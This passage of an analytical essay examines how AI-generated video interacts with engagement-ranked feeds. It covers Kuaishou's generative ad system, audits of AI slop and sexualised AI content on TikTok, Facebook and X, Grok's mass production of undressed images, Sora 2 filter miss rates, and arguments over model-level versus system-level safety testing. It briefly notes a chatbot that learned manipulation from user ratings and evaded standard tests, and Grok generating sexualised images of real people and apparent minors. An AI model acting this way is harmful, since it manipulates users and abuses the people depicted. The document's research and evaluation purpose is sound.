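Kuaishou's system joins the recommender and the generator more tightly. An ordinary recommender chooses from videos that already exist, so it can only offer the nearest match to what a user wants. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe how Kuaishou instead makes new video ads from its predictions, on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. The process has five steps:

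1. A model converts existing videos into codes. One set of codes describes the content, such as the people and topics in a video, and another describes the style, such as its rhythm and atmosphere.
2. The recommender uses a person's profile and past behaviour to predict the codes of the videos that person will want next.
3. A language model turns the predicted codes, together with details of the product, into instructions for each shot. These cover matters such as the scene, the camera movement and the pace.
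4. Three AI agents make the video. One plans the pictures, another the speech and music, and another the subtitles and effects. They can go back and revise the result up to twice.
5. Users' reactions train the recommender, the model that writes the instructions, and the agents.

In one example, the recommender starts with a woman aged 25 to 34 who seems interested in baby care, household goods and bargains, and the system produces an ad in a matching style. It needs neither a request from her nor an advertiser with a particular video in mind.

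The reward for each output is

user feedback − λ₁ × shortfall in interest alignment − λ₂ × shortfall in video quality

User feedback is the goal, and the other two terms set limits. Interest alignment measures how closely the output matches the predicted codes, and video quality covers how the video looks and how well its sound and effects fit the pictures. A shortfall is the distance below a minimum score, so an output gains nothing extra by exceeding the minimum. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust during training in response to outputs that fall short.

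For example, suppose λ₁ is 2 and one video scores 0.9 on user feedback but falls 0.1 short of the alignment limit. Its reward is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. Another video scores only 0.8 on feedback but meets both limits, so its reward is 0.8 and training favours it. For the agents that make the videos, Kuaishou set the limits well above the earlier model version's average scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, only about one in seven of the earlier version's videos would have met each limit.

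User feedback combines what people did, including clicks, likes, saves and purchases, with what Kuaishou's ranking models predict they would do. Cheng and colleagues added the predictions because real reactions are rare and arrive late. As a result, the models that help decide what people see also influence what the generator learns to make. If those models overrate ads that alarm new parents, the generator could learn to make more of them before many parents have reacted.

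The limit on interest alignment would not prevent this and could make it worse. It penalises a video for straying from the user's predicted interest, whatever that interest is. If a user's history suggests a fascination with extreme diets, a milder video might count as a poorer match. A limit on harm could take the same form as the two existing limits, but Cheng and colleagues do not describe one.

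In live tests, the full system raised ad revenue by 1.87% over a strong baseline that also predicted codes but used them to retrieve existing videos. Better codes alone, without any generation, raised it by 0.90%, so the rest of the system, including the generated videos, added just under one percentage point. Cheng and colleagues attribute the whole 1.87% to personalised generation, but their own breakdown does not support this. They give no margin of error and do not say how long the tests ran.

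A gain of about 1% would be worth a lot of money on a platform of this size, which gives Kuaishou a reason to continue. It does not show that users liked the ads more or that the ads were better for them. In a separate comparison, 20 people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, preferred the agents' videos in 52.9% of cases and videos from an older production process in 34.4%. AI judges also scored the videos on criteria that included an attention-grabbing opening and the urgency of the final appeal to buy. The scoring instructions did not cover whether the claims about the product were true.

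Cheng and colleagues report no measures of harm, such as the rates of misleading ads, user complaints or ads rejected by reviewers. Kuaishou may screen every generated ad before it runs, and the paper may not mention this because it is about raising revenue. So the most complete loop with published results provides no evidence either way on whether such a loop produces more borderline content.

### What still keeps the loop open

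Speed is one obstacle. Kuaishou's recommender predicts a user's interests in about a tenth of a second, but the agents take around 180 seconds to make a video, so the system relies on a store of finished videos instead of making one while the user scrolls. If a stored video matches the predicted codes, the user sees it. If only the content matches, the user sees the right subject in another style, and the system queues the missing version. If nothing matches, the user sees the nearest available video while the system prepares a better one for later.

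The ads therefore fit groups of people with similar predicted interests. Because many people can see the same ad, user reporting still works as a safeguard, and outside researchers could in principle collect the ad from several accounts. The delay also leaves time for a filter or a person to check each video before it is shown.

The recommender trains continuously on new views, clicks, watch time and purchases, while Kuaishou updates the instruction model and the agents only periodically. If viewers suddenly started to favor some kind of ad, the recommender would first predict different codes, which would change which videos the system makes, and the way the agents make them would change later.

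Training on reactions may also affect ads differently from ordinary posts. Advertisers want sales, and Kuaishou's reward includes purchases, so a video of staged cruelty that holds people's attention is of little use if it doesn't sell the product. An entertainment feed that earns money from time spent has no such reason to avoid it. Ads may carry a greater risk of false claims, though, because a false claim about a product can help to sell it. The results from Meta and Kuaishou therefore support the idea that a platform can profit from training a generator on reactions, but they are a poor guide to what the same method would do to videos that people watch for fun.

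Kuaishou's design does not depend on advertising, because the step that adds product details is optional. Cheng and colleagues note that the instruction model can work from the codes alone for ordinary videos. They also plan to speed up the agents until the system can generate videos on the fly. The system would then no longer need a store of finished videos, and there might be no time to check a video before anyone watches it.

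## What has been found in real feeds?

AI-generated videos are common on TikTok, and some that break or nearly break its rules have drawn millions of likes. But no published study appears to show that ranking by engagement caused this. Views and likes give an idea of a video's reach, but only a comparison with another ranking can show whether engagement ranking amplified it.

### AI videos on TikTok and Instagram

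The most careful count of AI-generated content comes from *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by the research organisation AI Forensics. In June 2025, the researchers set up new accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland. They searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history, #trump and the local words for "pope", and examined the top 30 results of each search. They studied search results rather than feeds because a feed depends heavily on what the user has already watched.

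Two people separately judged each item from only the pictures or video, so a label or hashtag could not influence them. They disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and about 4% of later items, and settled each disagreement by discussion.

About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and more than 80% of that imagery looked photographic. The share on Instagram was much lower, at 4.9% in one part of the report, though the report's figures for the three countries are all between 2% and 3%. On TikTok the share varied greatly by hashtag. It was zero for the Spanish word for "pope", which also means "dad", and over half for the Polish word in one of the two rounds of searches. The average depends on the choice of hashtags, and the researchers chose some topics partly because AI images about them had already gone viral, so a quarter is probably a poor estimate for TikTok as a whole.

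On TikTok, 58% of the AI videos in the first round and 41% in the second carried no label or other disclosure. On Instagram, only 3 of 13 AI posts had a label. Creators had added nearly all the TikTok labels, and Stanusch and colleagues found just one that came from the platform. A platform that used visible labels to decide which videos to demote would miss about half of the AI videos in this sample.

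The investigation also provides a weak test of whether TikTok's ranking amplifies AI posts. Users shared AI posts about 1.15 times as often as other posts, yet AI posts did not rank noticeably higher or lower in search results. This is some evidence against amplification, but the comparison covers only the top 30 results, and AI posts might have been more likely than others to get there. Search may also use different signals from the main feed.

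For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and judged 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) to be "slop", a common name for careless, low-quality AI content. In a similar test on YouTube's short-video feed, the figure was 104 out of 500 (21%). Kapwing also examined 10,742 videos on the pages for popular TikTok tags in 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category and about a third in health, history, and science and education, but less than 2% in fitness, music and fashion.

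Kapwing sells video tools and benefits from the publicity, though that doesn't make its count wrong. The 59% comes from a single account, which is a bigger problem. TikTok adjusts a feed to what the user watches, and someone deciding whether a video is slop may watch it for longer than usual. Kapwing does not report how long it watched each video, so the test itself may have caused TikTok to show more slop.

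Slop is also different from borderline content. One video in Kapwing's report teaches children to count cookies but shows the wrong number of them, which is poor teaching but not close to gore or nudity. A polished video of a synthetic doctor exaggerating the benefits of cherry juice is borderline, but Kapwing might not have counted it as slop, because its definition requires either obvious AI visuals or a low-quality compilation with an AI script and voice.

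Kapwing's 59% is a rough estimate of the share of slop in one new user's feed. To know whether TikTok's ranking raised that share, we would need to know how much of the video TikTok could have shown was slop. If it was 40%, the ranking increased slop's share by about half, but if it was 70%, the ranking reduced it. Kapwing notes that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but we can't turn that into a share without the total number of videos.

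### Accounts that post in bulk

A small number of specialised accounts may supply much of this material. In the AI Forensics sample, 121 of the 140 distinct AI videos on TikTok (86%) came from what Stanusch and colleagues call "agentic AI accounts". An account qualified if its ten most recent posts all consisted of AI imagery, so a person who made each AI video manually would also qualify. The finding is therefore good evidence that these accounts specialise in AI content, but weaker evidence that software runs them.

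Their posting histories show how an operator might post whatever attracts an audience. One account switched from crime stories to repetitive weight-loss advertisements. Another presented itself as a news channel but posted only sexualised AI-generated women as reporters.

A later study of TikTok found a much greater volume. According to Inside Telecom's *Gen-AI Content with Radical Anti-Immigration Themes Spread on TikTok*, researchers identified 354 automated accounts that had posted 43,000 videos in a month, some of them posting up to 70 times a day. The OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025) reports 4.5 billion views in one month, with anti-immigrant misinformation and sexualised content among the posts. The average is about 105,000 views per video, though a few very popular videos could account for most of the views.

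These figures measure reach, but they are weak evidence of whether ranking favoured the most harmful videos, because an account could also reach a large audience by posting very often. Suppose an account posts 2,000 videos in a month, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a million people, whatever its content. The account can expect about four of them to reach that many people without any advantage in the ranking.

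*TikTok polarization industry* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes 550 TikTok accounts that posted more than 5,800 AI videos of supposed protests, linked to 18 countries. The videos had more than 89 million views, an average of about 15,000 each. A person who ran at least three of the accounts told Maldita.es that the aim was to make money by attracting followers with emotional and polarising videos, then either joining TikTok's programme for paying creators or selling the account.

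This is direct evidence for the claim that creators supply more of what draws engagement, although it comes from one operator.

Facebook has similar accounts. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one that posts AI videos of American soldiers. It began posting in July 2026 and had over 113,000 followers by early October. In one video, the soldier asks viewers not to scroll past and to remember that he was someone's son. Viewers add to the watch time whether they stop out of sympathy or to work out whether he is real.

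### Sexualised and violent videos

The clearest borderline case is a group of Facebook accounts that post videos of sexualised, AI-generated young women. Tangermann (2026), in *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments*, reports that the videos come close to breaking Meta's rules on sexualised content. In one video, the character says that older men will probably scroll past her. It received almost 1,000 comments, including some from men who assured her that they would not.

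A ranking that rewards predicted comments would tend to favor such a video. But the engagement ratio r also depends on how many people saw it. With 20,000 viewers, 1,000 comments would be a rate of 5%, which would be extraordinary. With five million viewers, the rate would be 0.02%.

Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, found many Facebook accounts devoted to AI videos of coaches inappropriately touching young female athletes, some of whom looked like teenagers. Meta first judged the videos permissible, then reversed its decision when Dupré followed up. Until then, Facebook could rank them like any other permitted posts.

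A month earlier, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse* (Christian, 2026) reported that 19 accounts sharing violent AI videos of children were still up 24 hours after Futurism, a technology news site, sent Meta the list. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has also overturned the company's decision to leave up a sexualised Instagram video that reportedly used AI to impersonate a woman.

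These cases are evidence that enforcement is poor and that borderline or prohibited items get past the checks, which is the first link in the chain. The journalists went looking for such videos, so the cases do not show how often this happens. They also do not show whether the recommender brought people to the videos.

Euronews (2025) reports that a Maldita.es investigation of TikTok found more than 20 accounts with over 5,200 AI videos of young girls in revealing clothes or suggestive positions. Together the accounts had more than 550,000 followers and almost 6 million likes, an average of about 1,150 per video. Comments under the videos included links to Telegram groups that sold child sexual abuse material.

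Duffy points out in *Videos of sexually suggestive, AI-generated children are racking up millions of likes* that TikTok's rules already prohibit such videos, so enforcement failed. The likes show that the videos found an audience, but part of that audience may have come from the Telegram groups rather than from TikTok's recommendations. To separate the two, outsiders would need TikTok's data on where each view came from.

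### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot built into X. From late December 2025, users increasingly asked it to alter photographs that other people had posted of themselves, often to show those people in revealing clothes. The Grok account posted the results publicly. Several investigators tried to count these images.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. An AI model classified them, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted the images from a single day, and Bloomberg published the count in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) made a conservative estimate of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced a higher estimate by classifying a sample of 20,000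 images with the help of AI and scaling the result up to 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Investigator | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of the sample |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
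| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

The two totals work out to about 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour. These are reasonably close to Oh's figure, given that the counts used different definitions and dates. All the counts suggest that Grok was making thousands of sexualised images an hour.

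The numbers for children are less certain. About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, or roughly 400, appeared to show someone aged 18 or younger. A manual check found that 30 of these showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Scaling up from the full sample to 4.6 million images gives about 6,900 such images, whereas CCDH estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children. The estimates may differ because of the definitions, the dates or the AI model's guesses about age.

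X's response changed over two weeks. According to a timeline by Futurism (2026), on 9 January X limited image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images. The following week, X announced that it would block users from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever this was illegal (AFP report on Space Daily). Several governments had begun investigations by then.

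AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Grok's own website and app could still produce much more explicit material. The fall on X suggests limits on the generator can quickly reduce the supply of such images, although bad publicity may also have changed what users asked for.

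X was slower to remove images that had already been posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct URL.

The Grok counts measure how many images were generated, regardless of how often each was viewed. They are strong evidence that a generator attached to a social network can produce prohibited or borderline images very quickly, but they do not show that X's ranking favoured those images. Ranking may not have been necessary for the trend to spread, because users could see each other's requests in public replies and copy the wording.

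### Do AI posts spread further?

Researchers comparing AI posts with other posts need to account for who posted them, since an account with a million followers will usually get more views than one with a thousand. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) appears to be the only study to do this for a large set of real posts.

Researchers used Community Notes, a system in which volunteers on X write corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The researchers collected 82,076 posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. Using a language model to analyze the notes, they classified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3%, as containing AI-generated material.

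They then estimated how much further the AI posts spread after adjusting for followers, account age, verification, topic, tone, type of media and month.

| Outcome | AI posts compared with other misleading posts | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +40.2% | +12.3% |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |

The adjustment removes more than two-thirds of the difference in views, so comparing raw view counts would greatly exaggerate the advantage of AI posts.

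Engagement per view can also be roughly estimated from the adjusted figures. If an AI post gets 19.3% more likes from 12.3% more views, it gets about 1.06 times as many likes per view. For reposts, the ratio is about 1.03. Both advantages are small compared with the r of 2 in the earlier worked example. If a feed repeatedly distributed views in proportion to engagement, a ratio of 1.06 would raise the AI posts' share from 7.3% to about 9.6% after five rounds.

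The study also does not show that AI makes harmful content more popular. The AI posts were more often about entertainment, and the language model rated them as less believable and less harmful than the other misleading posts. Across the whole sample, posts with medium or high potential for harm got fewer likes and views than posts with low potential, but more reposts, so whether they were more popular depends on which measure a platform uses.

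Every post in the sample had attracted enough attention for someone to write a note about it. The sample therefore leaves out AI posts that nobody noticed and fakes that fooled the volunteers. The extra views could come from X's ranking, from people sharing posts with their followers, or from both. Drolsbach and colleagues describe their work as observational and do not claim that AI caused the extra spread.

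Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, found a larger effect in more recent data, but without adjusting for account size. They gathered about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or videos, up to January 2026. Each month they called the top 1% of posts viral, based on the sum of likes, reposts and replies, and calculated

virality share = a category's share of viral posts / its share of all posts

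A value of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as among the rest of the sample. The average was 1.56 for AI images, 1.25 for AI videos, and slightly below 1 for real images and videos with false captions. If AI images made up 16% of misleading image posts in a typical month, a value of 1.56 would mean they made up about 25% of the viral ones.

The AI posts drew relatively more likes, while falsely captioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts. A ranking that gave replies a very high weight, as Twitter's 2023 code did, might therefore promote an old war photograph with a false caption more than an AI-generated one. The first note also took longer to appear on AI videos (a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 for falsely captioned videos), so they had more time to spread before anyone proposed a correction.

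Experiments can avoid the problem of comparing different accounts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites one by Møller and colleagues in which 680 people tried several AI tools for social media. The tools increased engagement and the amount people wrote, but made the content seem lower in quality and less authentic. The experiment tested writing tools used by ordinary participants, so it is not evidence about accounts that mass-produce videos.

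### Errors in detection and choice of cases

Automatic detection is too unreliable to measure how much AI content people see. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated according to the notes. The most accurate system, GPT-5-mini, classified about 70% of the images correctly. It detected 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the authentic ones.

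With those error rates, a feed in which 5% of images were AI-generated would appear to contain 17%, and one with 50% would appear to contain 35%. If the true share were 25%, the detector would report almost exactly that, but nearly half of the images it flagged would be authentic. Researchers can correct for known error rates, but the rates change as generators improve. One specialised detector recognised 75% of AI images from early 2023 and only 39% of those from late 2025.

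Human judges can make mistakes too. The two people who coded each item for AI Forensics rarely disagreed, but both could have missed a convincing fake. Detection errors can also distort comparisons of reach, because people may mainly notice the AI videos that become popular.

Many of the cases also come from people who were looking for the worst material. The 5,200 sexualised videos that Maldita.es found on TikTok equal about 0.0004% of the 1.3 billion videos the platform had labelled as AI-generated. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the investigators were not trying to count them all. But a search for striking examples can't show how much higher, or what fraction of an ordinary user's views are of such videos.

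### Missing comparisons and bought attention

None of these investigations compared the same users' feeds under two rankings. Researchers could repeat the earlier experiments with ranked and chronological feeds on X and record which posts are AI-generated, but access is an obstacle. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into non-consensual AI images on the platform by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated systems. Marsh adds that the problem of such images on X goes well beyond Grok.

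Views and reactions may also be unrelated to what an ordinary audience likes. Kapwing found the comments under one AI video for children filled with short strings of meaningless letters, and says they boosted the video's visibility. If fake accounts wrote them, the recommender may have counted them as interest even though they didn't come from children or parents. An operator could likewise raise a cruel cartoon's apparent engagement ratio by buying likes.

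People can also pay to put content in feeds. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Meta had failed to detect 332 advertisements containing child sexual abuse material in 2026. Most of them promoted AI apps. Because these were paid advertisements, the number of people who saw them would be poor evidence about how Meta ranks ordinary posts, though the harm to the children in the pictures is the same either way.

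## Why do tests of the model alone miss this?

A model-level evaluation tests a generator outside the feed, with or without the filter. Testers run prompts through the generator and count the results that break the rules. This gives a company some idea of how often a hostile user could get a forbidden video past the filter. It doesn't measure how many people would watch that video, or the videos that barely comply with the rules.

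### What OpenAI tested in Sora 2

The hostile prompts in the Sora 2 test described earlier came from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce prohibited material. OpenAI reported both kinds of mistake the filter made for six categories.

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
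| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The test used a version of the model built to comply, so these rates describe the filter rather than the released model's tendency to make unsafe videos. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each category contained, so some of the differences between categories may be due to chance.

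The card mentions the Sora feed only briefly. OpenAI wrote that it kept videos that violated its policies out of the feed, applied stricter thresholds there, and aimed to make everything in the public feed suitable for teenagers. The card gives no error rates for these thresholds and does not discuss ranking, engagement or views. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes filtering out age-inappropriate content for teen accounts. This filter could be an extra layer of protection, or it could mean adults saw a less restricted feed than the card suggests.

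OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives the overall failure rate, 1.09%, as a share of all hostile prompts, including the many that produced a safe picture. It therefore can't be compared directly with Sora 2's miss rates, most of which are much higher. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a prohibited picture, the safeguards missed about 4.7% of such pictures overall, which is close to Sora 2's rate for violence, and about 22% in the category that covers help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing. The 2026 card does not report how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests or where the pictures go after a user downloads them.

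### Every output counts once, but some get far more views

A test gives each output the same weight, but a feed shows some outputs to many more people than others. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 248 million videos uploaded to Kuaishou and found that views were spread even more unevenly there than on Bilibili, a Chinese platform for longer videos.

Suppose a platform has a million videos, 1% of them harmful, and the 1,000 most popular receive 60% of all views. Suppose also that views are spread evenly within the top 1,000 and within the rest. If none of the top 1,000 is harmful, harmful videos get about 0.4% of all views. If 100 of the top 1,000 are harmful, harmful videos get about 6%. A test of randomly chosen videos would measure a failure rate of about 1% in both cases.

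Tests of the model alone can also miss failures that are rare per video but happen daily in a large feed. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3.3 million public Sora videos in 54 days, or about 61,000 a day. If one in 10,000 broke the rules, users would post about six such videos a day. At that rate, a test of 3,000 ordinary prompts would have a 74% chance of finding none. Hostile prompts are better at finding rare failures, but they don't show how often those failures happen in ordinary use or how many people see them, and one popular failure can reach more people than thousands of obscure ones.

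### Testers and creators have different aims

A creator who wants views may never need to break the rules that red teamers try to break. If a tester asks for a nude and gets a woman in a see-through dress, the test may count that as a success for the safeguards. In OpenAI's 2026 card, a higher share of safe pictures is better, and that share rose from 75.2% for the previous version to 77.0%. If some of the additional safe pictures were borderline, the score would have improved while the supply of borderline content grew.

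Real prompts also look different from test prompts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Video Clips to Creation Trajectory*, built a dataset of about 103,000 records from Sora. About half of the prompts for new videos had ten words or fewer, and about three-quarters of the records were single edits to an existing video. The researchers kept only records whose history they could trace, so edits may be less common on Sora as a whole.

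Edits are harder to test because their meaning depends on the video being edited. "Make her cry louder" is harmless in a scene about a dropped ice cream, but it makes the strawberry cartoon crueller. A creator can add a little cruelty with each edit and keep whichever version draws the most views. OpenAI's description of its Sora 2 test does not mention sequences of edits. A prompt set written before launch also can't include the trends that audiences later reward.

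### Repetition and vulnerable viewers

Some harm comes from seeing many similar videos. In *SILC* (2026), a study of how apps deliver short videos, regular TikTok users who donated their viewing histories watched an average of 332 videos a day. If one in 20 showed a very thin person describing a day's meals, a user would see about 17 a day, or 500 a month. Each could pass a check for content that encourages unhealthy dieting, and a filter that looks at one video at a time wouldn't account for how many similar ones the user had already seen.

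*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1980 experiment in which repetition made content more persuasive only up to a point. Researchers therefore can't estimate the effect of 500 videos by multiplying the effect of one by 500, and need to follow people over time.

A video's effect can also depend on the viewer's situation. For *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave Sora 2 the one-word prompt "Depression" 100 times. The people in the videos were nearly always alone, often with hoodies, windows and rain. Most viewers might find this a cliché, but someone in a depressive episode could react differently. The researchers analysed the videos and did not test their effect on viewers.

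A recommender can direct such videos to the people most likely to react to them. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran scripted accounts with four ages in three European countries. When the accounts searched for terms related to harm, 35–56% of the results were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of age and country, this was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate during ordinary scrolling. The increase was temporary, and the percentages are rough because the language model that labelled the videos agreed only moderately with native speakers. Still, the results suggest that two people using the same app can see very different amounts of harmful content.

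### The system changes after the test

OpenAI says its results for Images 2.5 apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested. A feed can change even if the generator and filter stay the same. For example, if a platform gives shares more weight in its ranking formula, cruel cartoons may get twice as many views with no change in the filter's score.

The product around a model can also change its output. Half of the "Depression" videos came from the Sora app and half from the API, the service through which other developers use the model. Flathers and colleagues found that 78% of the app's videos moved from depression towards recovery, compared with 14% of the API's. They made all the videos within a week. They suggest that the app added instructions or other controls, though they could not see OpenAI's internal set-up. A researcher who tested only the API would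 have got a much bleaker impression than app users did. With another subject, the app might have made the videos worse.

Training a generator on audience reactions changes the generator. Repeating the original test after each update would help but might not be enough, since standard tests often missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from user ratings.

### Is safety a property of the model?

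*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. Its main example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may look like any other message about a deadline. The harmful content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

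They similarly argue that a model that never wrote anything false could still contribute to disinformation by summarising true stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. The cherry-juice clip works similarly.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. A feed may cause harm that nobody intends. But the reasoning about missing context still applies, because a generator that makes a video for upload elsewhere has no information about who will see it, how often, or what they will see next to it. The main exception is material that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree models should refuse to make.

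Weidinger and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose testing at three layers, each of which adds context. For the cherry-juice clip, the tests might ask:

- **Capability:** does the generator make false or misleading health claims?
- **Human interaction:** do people who watch the clip conclude that they can stop taking their medicine?
- **Systemic impact:** do fewer people take their medicine once such clips are common?

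Researchers can work on all three at once. A ranked feed falls partly under human interaction and partly under systemic impact, because it affects what each person sees and which videos become common.

By October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues had found few evaluations of human interaction or systemic impact, and no evaluations of any kind for video. The Sora 2 card shows that companies now test video, but the published results for Sora 2 and Images 2.5 still cover only the capability layer.

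The scheme draws on safety engineering, where a system can fail even though each part passes its own test. In an example from recommenders that use generative models, Herlihy and colleagues showed GPT-4o a picture of used syringes and asked for an uplifting caption. The caption was about keeping communities "clean and green" and didn't mention the syringes. Someone who checked only the caption would find nothing wrong, but a recommender that relied on it could show the picture to people who wanted something cheerful.

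### Auditing each user's interactions

Personalised generation makes it harder to choose what to test, because the output depends on the user's history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 real users put test questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their own accounts. The results differed meaningfully from those of standard tests, in which the model has no information about the user. The study covered chatbots rather than feeds, but a generator that makes videos to fit a person's interests would raise the same problem.

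*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that audits should examine each user's interaction with the system over time. It criticises three assumptions behind many current audits: that testers can define harm outside real use, that members of a demographic group agree on what is harmful, and that people's views of harm don't change. For example, someone may at first like food suggestions based on their culture but later find them stereotyped.

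Cha proposes letting users flag harmful moments as they happen and, if they wish, explain them. Users could also adopt or reject descriptions written by others with similar experiences, which would leave each person with less work. Cha does not think a system should simply learn what harms each user, because people whose views differ from the default would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves.

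Automated judges may be a poor substitute for asking users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which outputs of a personalised research tool its users would dislike. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. However, the study measured satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with something that harms them.

That is also the main weakness of Cha's proposal when applied to feeds, because it covers only harm that people notice and report. A viewer who believes the synthetic doctor has no reason to flag the clip, and neither does someone who enjoys being told that a dangerous plan is brave. User reports would reveal some harms that model tests miss, but they could miss the cases in which engagement is most misleading.

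### The case for testing the model

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

Model tests have practical advantages. A company can run them before release, when no user has seen a harmful video. Once it has built an automated test, it can easily repeat it and compare versions on the same prompts, as OpenAI did with Images 2.0 and 2.5. In a feed test, by contrast, the audience and the supply of videos change from week to week.

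Worst-case tests are also useful when developers don't know where their model will be used. *AI as systems, not just models* points out that such tests estimate the worst behaviour of any system that someone could build on a model. This is a good way to look for a single catastrophic output, but it is less useful for finding harm that builds up over hundreds of mild ones.

Removing material at source also reduces what ranking can amplify. In the earlier example with an engagement ratio of 2, a 1% share of supply grew to 3.9% of views after two rounds. If a better filter cut the share of supply to 0.5%, it would grow to about 2.0% of views. A generator with a perfect filter for child sexual abuse images would add none to any feed, however the feed ranked posts. Limits on a generator can also work quickly, as they seem to have done with Grok. But a filter can't keep out borderline content that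 the rules allow.

### Who should test what

The maker of a generator often has no control over the feed. If someone makes the strawberry cartoon with one company's tool and uploads it to TikTok, the toolmaker can't see who watches it and can't reasonably be expected to measure TikTok's ranking. The toolmaker can still test what its generator produces, including how much of the output is borderline, and tell others what the test left out.

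TikTok has the views, reactions and ranking scores, so it is best placed to measure how many people see such videos and whether its ranking favours them. This fits Weidinger and colleagues' proposal that developers should have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and the companies that build applications for testing human interaction. Governments and other outside groups are often better placed to study effects on society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop the models.

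A company that runs both the generator and the feed, as OpenAI did with Sora and Meta does with Vibes, is responsible for both. It can trace a video from the prompt to the last view, so it can't reasonably treat a good score for its filter as evidence that its feed is safe.

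## How can the whole system be tested?

System-level evaluation measures what users see when the generator, filter, recommender and users interact, and what happens as a result. Some methods can be used before launch without putting anyone at risk, but they rely on predictions. Others involve real people and take months.

### What a test must fix in advance

The tester first has to define the harm precisely enough for two raters to agree. "Staged cruelty" could mean a scene in which a character suffers for the viewer's amusement, which covers the strawberry cartoon. The cherry-juice clip needs a different definition, and probably a rater with medical training.

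The result of a test can depend on whether it counts views, users or sessions. Suppose each user watches 100 videos a day and 0.2% of all views are of harmful videos. If those views are spread evenly across users, about 75% of users see at least one harmful video in a week. If they all go to 2% of users, each of those people sees ten a day and everyone else sees none. The share of harmful views is the same in both feeds, so a test needs to count affected users to detect the difference. For videos that do harm when watched in a run, such as those showing a very thin person's daily meals, the best unit may be a session, meaning one sitting with the app.

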